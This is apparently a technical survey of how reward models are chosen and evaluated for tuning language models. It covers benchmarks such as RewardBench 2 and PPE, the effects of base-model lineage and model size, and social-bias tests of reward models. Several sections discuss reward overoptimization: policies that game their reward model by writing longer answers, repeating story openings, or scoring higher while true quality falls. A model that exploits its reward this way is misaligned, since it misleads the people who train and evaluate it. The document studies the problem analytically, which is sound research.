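| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but the prompt has several right answers |

A typical Ties prompt asks for a color of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones, since a reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" would train a policy to say "red" for no good reason. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, and Ties has fewer prompts than Focus, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as each Focus prompt.

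Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), another benchmark from 2024, has two parts. The human-preference part uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The correctness part uses models' right and wrong answers to five existing tests, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MATH (competition mathematics). Malik and colleagues warn that reusing such tests risks contamination, because developers also use them to evaluate the tuned models.

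Among reward models trained without deliberately corrupted data, RewardBench 2 gives much the same ranking as RewardBench, but that ranking only loosely matches the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE's human-preference part. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.97 with RewardBench and 0.89 with PPE's human-preference part. However, the researchers had deliberately flipped preference labels in the training data for three of the models, and these three scored far below the rest on nearly everything. Without them, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.90 with RewardBench but only about 0.46 with PPE's human-preference part.

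### How much of the score comes from the base model

Malik and colleagues trained 120 scalar reward models, varying the base model, the preference data and the training settings. With the same combined preference data, the best reward model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9 on RewardBench 2, while the best one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 73.3, although the two base models are nearly the same size.

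Training after pretraining accounts for much of the difference in reward model scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tülu 3 8B models all descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, but the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8, while those built on the Tülu models scored between 68.2 and 68.7. A base model's strengths and weaknesses in particular subjects also seem to carry over to the reward model. Qwen's instruction-tuned models are good at mathematics, and the reward model built on one of them scored 71.6 in mathematics, slightly more than a reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On safety, the Qwen-based reward model did worse than every other 7- or 8-billion-parameter reward model in the comparison.

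The preference data can matter as much as the base model. The Qwen reward model scored 63.7 when trained only on the Tülu mixture, which contains 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled. Adding 80,000 pairs from the Skywork collection raised the score to 73.3. The Skywork data helped most with focus and safety, while the Tülu data helped most with factuality. Two reward models with the same average can therefore be good at different things, and a developer who mainly cares about mathematics would do better to look at the mathematics score than at the average.

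### Where a better reward model helped

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) provide the simplest evidence for choosing a more accurate reward model. They first cleaned HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences. They asked GPT-4 four times which of two answers was better and dropped the pairs on which its verdicts split evenly, along with toxic, empty and duplicate ones. On the cleaned test data, some reward models from published research were barely more accurate than guessing. They then ran PPO with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters each.

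| Reward model | Ranking accuracy, cleaned HH-RLHF (mixed test set) | RewardBench average | Reward score of the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 59.2 | −8.5 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 66.0 | −8.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 64.0 | −7.7 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 74.7 | −7.5 |

The tuned models rank in the same order as their reward models' accuracy on the cleaned data. The match is weaker elsewhere. On the helpfulness prompts, Pythia produced a better tuned model than Starling (−7.2 against −7.5) despite being eight points less accurate on them, and RewardBench would have ranked Ziya above Pythia. The larger limitation is that Liu and colleagues graded the tuned models with reward scores. The experiment therefore shows that accurate reward models lead to answers that score well with a reward model, but not that those answers are more often correct.

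Meng and colleagues reported both kinds of outcome when they used ArmoRM instead of PairRM to label their preference pairs. They tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO, their own method related to DPO, and with DPO and seven other algorithms. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favor longer answers. GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems.

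| Algorithm and labeller | Judged win rate | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 26.0% | 67.1% | 68.7% |
| SimPO, PairRM | 44.7% | 65.6% | 50.7% |
| SimPO, ArmoRM | 53.7% | 66.5% | 55.7% |
| DPO, PairRM | 40.3% | 66.9% | 49.8% |
| DPO, ArmoRM | 48.2% | 67.3% | 54.5% |

Relabelling improved SimPO's win rate by nine points, its knowledge score by about one and its mathematics score by about five. Meng and colleagues also changed two of SimPO's settings, including beta, between the runs, so the new labels may not account for all of the improvement.

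Win rates rose with ArmoRM's labels for all nine algorithms, by seven points on average. GSM8K scores rose for seven algorithms and fell for two, for an average gain of two to three points, and MMLU scores rose by less than half a point. The better reward model therefore reliably raised the judge's ratings, but had a smaller, less consistent effect on how many answers were correct.

With either labeller, all nine algorithms left the model worse at GSM8K than before tuning, though the better labels reduced the loss in most cases. The reward model may not be the cause, since Meng and colleagues also suspect the training data, the settings and a mismatch in how the test formats its prompts. They found that adding a supervised term to SimPO, which directly raises the probability of the chosen answers, brought the GSM8K score back up from 55.7% to 64.1%. It also cut the win rate from 53.7% to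 41.4%, so a developer who selected for win rate alone would have rejected the version that was better at mathematics.

### Best-of-N follows the benchmark, PPO mostly doesn't

Malik and colleagues tested their benchmark, RewardBench 2, on a much larger scale with best-of-N. Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests. For each of 113 reward models, they calculated how well Tülu would have done if it had always given the answer that the reward model scored highest. Tülu's average score across the seven tests had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. Six of the tests have answers that can be checked and the seventh is AlpacaEval 2, so this result mostly concerns task accuracy.

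This is strong evidence that a higher-scoring reward model makes best-of-N more accurate, at least for a policy like this one. The result is expected, because each benchmark item also involves choosing the best of four answers. Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies too, but more of the 16 answers were then correct, so those results were less informative about the reward models. For a policy that already gets most questions right, a few points on the benchmark probably matter less than the correlation suggests.

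The results differed with PPO. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with each of 17 reward models, using Tülu's prompts and again starting from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version tuned with DPO on the Tülu preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Average with best-of-16 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tülu model, data include the Tülu mixture | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
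| Built on a Tülu model, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built on a Tülu model, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, also ranked first of the 17 in best-of-16. But when used as the reward for PPO, it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. The most successful PPO run used a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark.

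Malik and colleagues give no correlation for PPO, but their results for each reward model are enough to calculate one. Across all 17 reward models, the benchmark score and the PPO average correlate at about 0.72. Without the three trained on flipped labels, the correlation is about −0.72. For the same 14, the benchmark score's correlation with best-of-16 is 0.66. Among the nine reward models in the top row, scores span 19 points, but the PPO averages differ by barely one point and have no clear relation to the score. The benchmark can therefore help rule out bad reward models before PPO, but not choose among decent ones.

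Each PPO figure comes from the best checkpoint across several settings, so it reflects what a reward model can achieve when the developer knows when to stop training. Differences between reward models that appear only late in training, when overoptimization sets in, would not show up in these figures.

The negative correlation comes from the Llama-based and Skywork-only reward models. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share the policy's lineage, meaning it starts from the policy itself or a close relative, and should be trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO. Lineage is narrow here, since Tülu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different lineages even though they have the same pretrained parent. The gap persisted when the researchers repeated the mismatched runs with a smaller beta.

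It is unclear why lineage matters so much. One clue is that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers written by the model they were built on, which Malik and colleagues found by comparing scores for eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Training data may also contribute. The Tülu mixture includes answers by Tülu 3 8B SFT, and in Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on a policy's own answers tended to have higher reward variance on those answers. But one of the Llama-based reward models was trained on this same mixture and still reached only 56.4, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

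All 17 runs also started from the same policy. The results would look the same if Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were a poor base for PPO reward models. Training a Llama policy with both kinds of reward model would separate the two explanations. *RewardBench 2* recommends applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from one's own pipeline, rather than downloading the finished reward model. That advice is sensible under either explanation.

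### A lower-scoring reward model that labelled better data

A reward model's benchmark score can also be misleading when the model only labels pairs for DPO. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two labellers. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a scalar reward model, led RewardBench at the time with 94.3. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model prompted to grade each answer from 0 to 9, scored 84.0. Both graded four answers to each instruction, and the resulting pairs were used to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with DPO. The policy trained on the Llama model's labels did better on all six evaluations, by 1.4 points on average.

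The two labellers differ in size, format and base model, so the comparison can't show why the Llama labels were better. He et al. infer that RewardBench undervalues generative reward models. Alternatively, developers may have begun to tune reward models to RewardBench. Malik et al. describe the Skywork data as selected to produce very high scores on existing benchmarks. They also found that RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores agreed less for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they take as a possible sign of such tuning.

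In He and colleagues' experiments, the labeller's prompt made more difference than the choice of labeller. With the Llama model and the instructions held fixed, simply asking the labeller to grade one answer at a time led to an average of 43.5 after DPO. Showing it two answers together, with detailed guidelines and a request for an explanation, led to 40.3. Most of that gap comes from judged benchmarks. The score on Arena-Hard, a judged set of difficult user requests, fell from 33.8 to 29.6, while the score on a suite of mathematics, coding and reasoning tests fell only from 58.3 to 57.7. A generative reward model's benchmark score reflects both the model and its prompt, and changing the prompt can cancel out the advantage of a better model.

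The PPE study trained one model per reward model with DPO, then collected 12,190 human votes on the models' answers to check which benchmark measures predicted success. Human votes avoid having one language model grade another, but they measure preference rather than correctness. Because the answer pairs used for DPO were fixed before training, the test also can't show how well a reward model scores the new answers generated during PPO.

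### Equal scores, opposite results

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) did use PPO, with two generative reward models that score almost the same on benchmarks. RRM-32B is a specialised reward model with 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge. They score 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2. These figures are higher than Malik and colleagues' because Lai and colleagues split each four-answer item into three pairs and left out the Ties domain. The two models also differ by less than one point on PPE's human-preference part and on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people compare each pair of answers and explain their choice.

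The experimenters trained the policy, Qwen3-8B, in two runs, one with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and one with RRM-32B. For each prompt, the reward model compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model, and the policy received +1 if it won and −1 if it lost. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average on eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. The second run is a clear case of overoptimization, and no one could have predicted from the three benchmark scores which reward model would cause it. Overly long answers are an unlikely cause, since the experimenters gave −1 to any answer much longer than the fixed one.

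Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call spurious correctness, in which the reward model picks the right answer but generates the wrong reason for it. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. The reward model rightly prefers the more sympathetic of two replies, but the reason it generates is that the reply has a bulleted list. The verdict is correct as long as the more sympathetic reply has the list. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write lists without learning to write sympathetically.

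Gemini-3-Pro wrote a reference explanation for every pair, then checked whether the reward model's explanation named the same decisive factor. The rate of spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts that fail this check. On RewardBench 2 it was 36.7% for RRM-32B and 20.1% for Qwen3-14B, and on HelpSteer3 it was 59.0% and 40.0%. Multiplying the ranking accuracy by the share of correct verdicts that pass gives a "fidelity score", which on RewardBench 2 was 56.0 for RRM-32B and 70.2 for Qwen3-14B.

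Across the trained policies, the fidelity score correlated with the average benchmark result at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ranking accuracy. There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. PPO uses only the verdict, so a bad explanation matters only if it reveals a rule that will produce wrong verdicts on later answers, and the reasons language models state are not always the ones behind their choices. The check also depends heavily on one model, Gemini-3-Pro, which had the lowest rate of all the judges tested, 1.7%, but was compared with explanations it had written itself. People agreed well with its checks, which is reassuring, but the sample was only 53 cases.

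The correlations also depend on a single collapsed run, the one using RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations across the remaining six policies are 0.65 to 0.81 for ranking accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score, so the fidelity score still does better, but by a much smaller margin. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same model family as the policy, so the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues describe could account for part of its contrast with RRM-32B.

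A controlled comparison by Lai and colleagues gives the explanation better support. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B further as reward models in two ways. RLVR rewarded every correct verdict, while R-Align rewarded a correct verdict only if the model's reasoning also matched the reference. At 8B, the two methods' ranking accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on all three datasets, but R-Align had lower rates of spurious correctness and produced a better policy (59.7 against 57.6). At 14B, R-Align also produced the better policy (61.7 against 59.4), though its ranking accuracy was higher too. One result does not fit the explanation. The 14B RLVR model was spuriously correct more often than the original Qwen3-14B (29.0% against 20.1% on RewardBench 2), yet it produced a slightly better policy.

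These averages mix task accuracy with judged quality. Five of the eight benchmarks have answers that a program or answer key can check: two years of the AIME mathematics competition, the GPQA science questions, a coding test and an instruction-following test. In the other three, a language model grades conversations. Averaging the two groups separately changes the conclusion.

| Reward model used for PPO | Ranking accuracy (RewardBench 2 pairs) | Spurious correctness | Five checkable tests | Three judged benchmarks |
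|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before tuning) | – | – | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7% | 24.6% | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with RLVR | 89.2% | 25.9% | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with R-Align | 89.8% | 21.7% | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 20.1% | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-14B with RLVR | 88.1% | 29.0% | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B with R-Align | 92.0% | 14.6% | 57.0 | 69.5 |

Across these six policies, ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2 has a correlation of 0.96 with the judged results but about −0.3 with the checkable tests. The fidelity score's correlation with the checkable tests is also weak, at about 0.2. The table provides no evidence that more accurate reward models raise task accuracy. Six policies are too few to show that they lower it, and an AIME exam has so few questions that one answer can move the score by several points. Every tuned policy did somewhat worse on the checkable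 tests than the untuned one. The loss was smallest when the reward model was Qwen3-8B, the policy's own starting model, which had the lowest ranking accuracy of the six.

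## What a larger reward model changes

Developers usually train a larger reward model because it ranks answers more accurately. Its scores may also stay useful for longer as the policy drifts away from the answers that the reward model learned to judge. A fixed benchmark can't measure this benefit, and the reward model's own score can't reveal overoptimization, so developers need a second, more trusted grader to measure it.

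### How size delays overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of human graders, because human grading throughout dozens of training runs would cost too much. This "gold" grader was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, with PPO or best-of-N, and tracked the gold score.

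The gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The constant $a$ mostly sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon the rise slows and reverses. In best-of-N, N determines the KL divergence, which is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and about 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

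Under PPO, a single value of $a$ worked for reward models of every size, while $b$ fell smoothly as they grew. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where the gain is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. A smaller $b$ therefore makes the peak come later and, if it lies beyond $d = 1$, makes it higher. In an invented example, $a = 1$ for two reward models, and $b$ is 0.5 for the smaller and 0.4 for the larger. At a KL divergence of 1, both policies have gained exactly 1 point, so a developer who stopped both runs there would see no benefit from the larger reward model. The smaller reward model's policy peaks at a divergence of 7.4 with a gain of 1.36, and the larger one's at 20 with a gain of 1.79.

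Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to distribution shift, and they interpret the decline in $b$ as a sign that larger reward models are more robust to this shift.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size ranked answers little better than chance, and the larger models needed about as many comparisons as the smaller ones to do better. Above that threshold, more data helped models of every size, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons did not raise it.

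The gold grader is a reward model with the same architecture as the ones trained on its labels, so the experiment misses any error they share. It also did not test whether people liked the tuned models' answers. The curve seems to extend beyond PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's win rates in place of a gold score. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the curve's exact shape is still uncertain. Smaller policies, which in DPO take over the reward model's role, relied more on simple features such as length.

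### How the amount of preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats tuning as a selection problem, in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward satisfies

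$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of $m$ random draws from a normal distribution lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above the mean, and $M$ comparisons can cover no more than $2M$ answers. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model can't raise the limit. More data raises it only slowly: going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 25%.

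Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by training reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. The predicted square root of the logarithm explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

The bound holds for any method of turning the comparisons into scores, provided that the comparisons are the only source of information about quality. A large reward model also has information from pretraining, so size can matter even when the data are fixed. For instance, the model has learned a good deal about arithmetic before it is trained on any comparisons, so it can judge answers unlike any in its training pairs. Size should therefore help most where knowledge from pretraining helps to tell good answers from bad ones.

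### Larger reward models and test scores

The results of Ivison and colleagues fit that expectation. They trained 13- and 70-billion-parameter reward models on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 model-labelled pairs, and on a mixture of UltraFeedback with five other datasets. They used each reward model to tune Tülu 2 13B with PPO. Before PPO, Tülu 2 13B scored 46.0 on GSM8K and averaged 56.8 on the whole test suite.

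| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

When trained on UltraFeedback, the larger reward model raised the policy's GSM8K score by five points but its overall score by only 0.6. When trained on the mixture, it added half a point on GSM8K and nearly six on the judged benchmark AlpacaEval 2. Data mattered more than size for mathematics. The policy trained with the 70B reward model scored 6.5 points lower on GSM8K when that reward model was trained on the mixture instead of UltraFeedback. Ivison and colleagues suspect that noisy pairs from StackExchange harmed the larger model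 more because it has more capacity to fit them.

The five-point gain may be unreliable. Every GSM8K score in the paper is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 questions, so five points would be ten answers. But a repeat with a different policy supports the gain. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, replacing an 8B reward model with a 70B one raised the reasoning score (GSM8K and a set of logic puzzles and similar tasks) from 57.0 to 60.8. The overall average rose by 0.9, while coding and factual knowledge each fell by about a point.

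A larger reward model also made it easier to benefit from well-chosen prompts. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on prompts from GSM8K's own training set, their best policy, tuned with a 70B reward model, reached 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse with mathematics prompts than with the general prompts it was trained on. But even with the 70B reward model, the Llama 3 policy's reasoning score fell to 40.6 when PPO used a mix of general, mathematics and coding prompts.

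*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compares reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data, by using each to tune a 9-billion-parameter policy. The experiments also vary the tuning algorithm and the number of answers the policy writes to each prompt. The reasoning columns average the scores on four of the paper's tests: GSM8K, MATH, the GPQA science questions and the LiveCodeBench programming problems.

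| Algorithm and answers per prompt | Reasoning, 9B reward model | Reasoning, 32B reward model | MMLU, 9B reward model | MMLU, 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 45.6 | 45.6 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| PPO, 4 answers | 47.6 | 49.2 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| PPO, 16 answers | 48.5 | 49.6 | 71.1 | 69.4 |
| GRPO, 4 answers | 47.4 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| GRPO, 16 answers | 48.3 | 49.5 | 72.2 | 71.4 |

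The larger reward model produced better reasoning in all four settings, by one to two points. It produced better reasoning with four answers per prompt than the smaller one did with sixteen. Under PPO, however, general knowledge declined, and the loss on MMLU grew from 1.0 to 2.0 points as the number of answers rose. GRPO caused no such loss with the same reward model, so size alone can't explain the decline.

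On AlignBench, a judged test of general chat, training with the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one overfitted noise in the preference labels. This is plausible because the reward models learned reasoning tasks from answers marked right or wrong, but chat from preference pairs. A larger model can use its extra capacity to learn what makes a solution correct, but it may also use it to memorise inconsistent preferences.

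The benefit of tuning shrank as the policy grew. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on three of the reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for the 9B policy to 1.9 for a 200B one. Gao and colleagues also found that a 6B policy's gold score rose less than a 1.2B policy's, although both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) extended the range of reward model sizes to 72 billion parameters. They used reward models from 7B upwards to tune AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The 72B reward model gave the best result on Arena-Hard when the scoring corrected for style. It also led to about 3% higher accuracy than the 7B reward model on the 2025 AIME, roughly one problem in thirty. On code, the choice of reward model changed scores by less than 1%.

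The smallest reward model, at 7B, rewarded longer answers. As the policy's reward rose, its answers grew longer, and it scored much better on Arena-Hard without the style correction than with it. Length stayed much more stable with the 72B reward model. Wang and colleagues also found that the smaller reward models gave noisier scores, so training with them needed a KL penalty and rescaled rewards to remain stable, while training with the larger ones did not. A larger reward model may therefore help partly by leaving the developer less to tune.

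Size mattered much less when the reward model only labelled pairs for DPO. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) used RRM-7B and RRM-32B, two generative reward models that reason before giving a verdict, to label 80,000 pairs for tuning Qwen2.5-7B. The larger model ranked answers to knowledge, mathematics and science questions with 80.7% accuracy, against 70.3% for the smaller. When picking the best of 32 answers to such questions, the larger was right 77.4% of the time and the smaller 66.8%. After DPO, however, the two policies scored 55.4 and 53.8 on Arena-Hard, a gap smaller than the margin of error. Arena-Hard measures judged quality rather than correctness, so the DPO comparison may not test what the larger model does better.

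RRM-32B worked well here as an offline labeller, although the PPO run that used it in Lai and colleagues' experiment collapsed. This fits with offline DPO being less exposed than PPO to a reward model's errors.

### Larger judges for creative writing

The widest study of reward model size uses stories, which have no correct answers to check against. Raychev and colleagues trained generative judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and used them to tune policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO. Their gold grader was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on votes for Reddit stories. They trained the smaller judges on its labels for about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories. During tuning, the judge compared each new pair of stories in both orders, and the training program discarded pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out.

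Every ten steps, they saved stories from the policy and had the gold judge compare them with stories from other runs. They turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

Training with a larger judge produced a better policy, even when the smaller judge was already larger than the policy. The table gives the average rating of the five best snapshots from each run, for several judges used to train a 4B policy. The Thinking judges reason before giving a verdict.

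| Judge | Average of five best ratings |
|---|---|
| 4B Answer-Only | 1467 |
| 8B Answer-Only | 1513 |
| 14B Answer-Only | 1630 |
| 8B Thinking | 1488 |
| 14B Thinking | 1437 |

The gains from size were steady for Answer-Only judges and uneven for Thinking judges. A fit to all 16 runs associates each doubling of an Answer-Only judge's size with a gain of 136 Elo points, and each doubling of its policy's size with a somewhat larger gain of 176. At a combined 12 billion parameters, an 8B policy with a 4B Answer-Only judge beat a 4B policy with an 8B judge, 1645 to 1513. With Thinking judges, the 4B policy with the 8B judge won, 1488 to 1402. These are single runs, so the fit describes these experiments but is a poor basis for predicting the gain from another doubling.

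### More accurate judges, worse policies

Thinking judges agreed with the gold labels on fixed pairs of stories more often than Answer-Only judges did at every size. But they usually did worse as graders during tuning, where Answer-Only judges produced the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings with matching policy and judge sizes.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-Only lead at peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
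|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals reflect only uncertainty from the sample of comparisons, so results from a second training run could fall outside them.

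The Thinking runs also lost more of their gains, falling an average of 130 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 60 for Answer-Only. In a separate set of ratings, one 4B policy clearly overoptimized against its 4B Thinking judge. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from that judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. With a 4B Thinking judge, the 8B policy peaked at around step 130, far earlier than the smaller policies. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect of policy size, but they measured progress by KL divergence, and a larger policy may reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

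Greater accuracy did not help within the Thinking format either. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B judge at several points in its training and tuned a policy with each version. The judge that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than the later version that was 82.3% accurate. Raychev and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which they did not test. Training rewarded the judge for correct verdicts regardless of its reasoning, so it may have learned arguments that reach the right verdict only on familiar stories. This resembles the spurious correctness that Lai and colleagues measured.

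The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. All the models also come from the Qwen3 family. The gold judge is an Answer-Only model, so its preferences may be closer to those of the Answer-Only judges than to those of the others.

Some of the best-rated stories give reason to doubt that the gold judge tracks quality. In the run that paired a 4B policy with a 4B Answer-Only judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated snapshot opened with the same line, which a reader might not mind in a single story but would after ten.

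As a small check, Raychev and colleagues had Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model, compare stories from the best Answer-Only and Thinking policies in two settings, on 40 prompts each. It preferred the Answer-Only story in 42 of 80 comparisons: 17 of 40 with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges. Based on the gold ratings, Answer-Only should have won about 27 and 33 of these. Eighty comparisons are too few to show which format is better, but they suggest that the gold judge overstates the Answer-Only advantage. The second judge is also a Qwen3 model, and no people rated the stories.

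### Size against data and format

The most consistent gain from a larger reward model is in mathematics and reasoning. Ivison et al., Hou et al. and Wang et al. all found this gain, usually one to five points, using different policies and algorithms. The exception is Ivison et al.'s mixed-data comparison, where a reward model five times larger barely improved the GSM8K score. Scores on code and factual knowledge either barely changed or rose in some comparisons and fell in others.

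Judged quality also tended to rise with reward model size, but this is harder to interpret because the judge is usually another language model. The improvement was clear on stories and on Arena-Hard with style correction. For the RRM labellers it was within the margin of error, and on AlignBench the smaller reward model gave the better result. Wang and colleagues also saw steadier answer length with the larger reward model, a different kind of benefit that is consistent with the delayed overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' curves.

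A developer with a fixed budget may do better by spending it on data first. Hou and colleagues found that adding new prompts to a reward model's training set improved best-of-N performance on mathematics more than adding the same number of answers to existing prompts.

The effect of format depends on what the reward model is used for. On RewardBench, moving from 7B to 32B raised accuracy by about nine points for RRM and about ten for judges trained on the same data to answer without reasoning. Reasoning added only one or two points overall, but seven to ten on the benchmark's reasoning questions. In the story experiments, training with the 4B Answer-Only judge produced a better policy than training with the 14B Thinking judge (1467 to 1437), if the gold judge's ratings are right. Ivison and colleagues recommend a large reward model for PPO but add that their 13B one did almost as well, which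 makes it a reasonable choice when compute is limited.

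## Social biases and values measured in reward models

A developer who picks the largest reward model, or the one with the best benchmark score, relies on evidence about correctness, helpfulness and safety. RewardBench contains very little about how a reward model treats different groups of people. Even a small preference could matter, because at the optimum, tuning multiplies the odds of a favoured feature, such as a bulleted list or a pronoun, by $e^{b/\beta}$, where $b$ is the extra reward for the feature and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty.

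### How a bias test becomes a reward-model test

Researchers designed most tests of social bias for models that write text. To use one on a reward model, they turn each item into a prompt with two possible answers that differ in the group or stereotype they mention, and record which answer scores higher. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) does this with two well-known tests. StereoSet offers stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and irrelevant continuations of a short text. WinoGender has sentences about 60 occupations, each in versions that differ only in a pronoun.

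| | StereoSet | WinoGender |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "My professor is a Hispanic man" | "The technician told the customer that" |
| Possible answers | "He came here illegally" (the stereotype), "He is a legal citizen" (the anti-stereotype) or "The knee was bruised" (irrelevant) | "he could pay with cash", or the same with "she" or "they" |
| Pairs per comparison | 2,123 | 240 |

If $\hat p_a$ is the share of pairs in which an answer of type $a$ scores higher than one of type $b$, the preference for $a$ is

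$$\text{log-odds}_{a/b} = \log \frac{\hat p_a}{1 - \hat p_a}$$

A value of 0 means each type wins half the time, 0.5 means $a$ wins 62% of the time, and 1 means $a$ wins 73% of the time. A negative value means $b$ wins more often. In the main StereoSet comparison, $a$ is the anti-stereotype, so a negative value indicates a preference for stereotypes.

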